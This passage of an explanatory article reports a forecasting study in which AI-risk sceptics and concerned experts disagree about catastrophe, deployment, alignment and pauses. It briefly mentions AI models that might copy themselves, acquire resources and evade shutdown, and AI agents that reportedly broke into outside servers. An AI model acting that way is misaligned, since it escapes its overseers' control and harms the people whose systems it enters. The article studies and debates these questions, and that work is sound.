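Disagreement over whether the technology will arrive explains almost none of that gap. Participants gave forecasts for "powerful AI", defined as AI that exceeds people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. If the sceptics had adopted the concerned group's odds of arrival, their estimate of the risk would hardly have changed.

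The groups differed more over whether powerful AI would be widely used. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would build it by 2100 but neither deploy it widely nor go extinct because of it, compared with 4% for the concerned group. The question covered high costs and other reasons for limited deployment as well as "coordinated human decisions", so it is unclear how much of this gap reflects different expectations about coordination. The gap is also far too small to explain why the groups' risk estimates differ by a factor of more than 160.

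The two groups disagreed more about what would happen after powerful AI arrived. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045. The median sceptic said 2450, and three sceptics said never. Sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, and thought AI would take longer to master physical work than mental work. They also doubted that AI would develop goals that led it to kill everyone, and thought killing everyone would be very difficult.

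Part of the gap comes from the strict definition of catastrophe. It required either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. When the study asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population or a very large fall in human well-being, the groups came much closer together over the long run:

| When a bad outcome from AI happens | Median concerned participant | Median sceptic |
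| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in that period | 60% | 70% |

So the two groups disagreed more about when AI would do serious harm than about whether it ever would. This gives some support to a different form of the arrival claim, because they disagreed about when AI will become more powerful than people, but not much about when it will become better than people at most intellectual work.

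### Would news about alignment or coordination change their minds?

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how various events before 2030 would change their risk estimates. One event was a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought about it carefully agreed should work. The median concerned participant would have lowered their estimate from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's estimate, already close to zero, would not have changed.

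This evidence that worried people believe the technical-success claim is weaker than it first appears, because participants mostly answered by imagining the kind of world in which the event would happen. A world with an agreed solution by 2030 might also have slower AI progress or better governments. The median concerned participant gave such a solution only a 5% chance.

The same group thought a long war between major powers would raise the risk from 25% to 40%, and gave such a war an 11.5% chance. Weighted by likelihood, they would learn more from news about war than from news about a solution. Their estimates clearly depended on relations between states as well as technical progress.

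The study also included a question about an enforced international pause of at least six months. The median sceptic gave it a 3% chance and would have lowered their estimate of the risk only from 0.1% to 0.09% if it happened. A question about an intergovernmental AI safety body that included the United States and China was among the most informative for sceptics, but they would still have learned very little from the answer. In expectation, learning the answer to either question would leave the two groups' estimates slightly further apart.

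These results don't show that a pause or a new body would achieve little, because they measure what people would believe after an event, not what the event would cause. For example, governments might agree to a pause because they had seen something alarming, so news of the pause could make people more worried even if the pause itself made them safer.

How participants revised their estimates may be more revealing. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered theirs during the project, and three of those six cited the political response to AI as a reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because coordination and a slowdown now seemed more likely. Yet the group had often said that new policies would not change their estimates much.

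The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Even so, the expected effect of learning the answer was to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair from opposite groups. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents could break into outside servers, but that alone would not meet all of the question's conditions.

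### Why did so much discussion change so little?

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for their disagreement. They started from different assumptions about what needs explaining. Sceptics thought many separate things would have to go wrong for AI to kill everyone, while concerned participants thought many separate things would have to go right for people to survive. One participant called these ways of thinking "default-success" and "default-failure".

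The risk estimate depends heavily on whether catastrophe or survival requires several things to happen together. Suppose there are four independent events, each with a 50% chance. The risk is about 6% if a catastrophe requires all four, and about 94% if survival does. The coordination claim and the technical-success claim similarly differ over how many things have to go right.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast and sorts their premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Disagreements in the forecasting study include examples of the first three. The strict meaning of "catastrophe" is a matter of definition, and when AI overtakes people is a matter of fact.

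The clearest causal disagreement was about whether a year of world economic growth above 15% before 2070 would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Ten participants thought it would make one more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control very capable AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. Both groups of participants included people with each view, so agreeing on whether such growth would happen would not have settled the argument.

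Moral differences may matter less. One sceptic thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high. People with very different estimates could therefore support the same inspections or limits. They might still disagree about expensive measures, because whether those are worth their price depends much more on the size of the risk.

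The study can't show how common either view is, because the researchers chose 22 people who already disagreed. Even within each group, people often disagreed about which events would be good or bad signs. The larger panel's forecasts showed that individual experts are also unsure, so much doubt would remain even if the two groups agreed.

No one has a record of accurate forecasts about the end of the century. Most research on forecasting skill covers political questions resolved within two years. Some answers also changed when participants spent longer on them. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group treated two escalating disasters caused by AI before 2030 as a major warning sign. After about an hour on a similar question, the median participant said such disasters would lower the risk, though individual answers varied widely.

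Short-term results are some evidence of who understands AI progress better. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, so the superforecasters were off by about ten years and the experts by about five. That is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress, but they could still be right that a very capable AI would not want to kill anyone.
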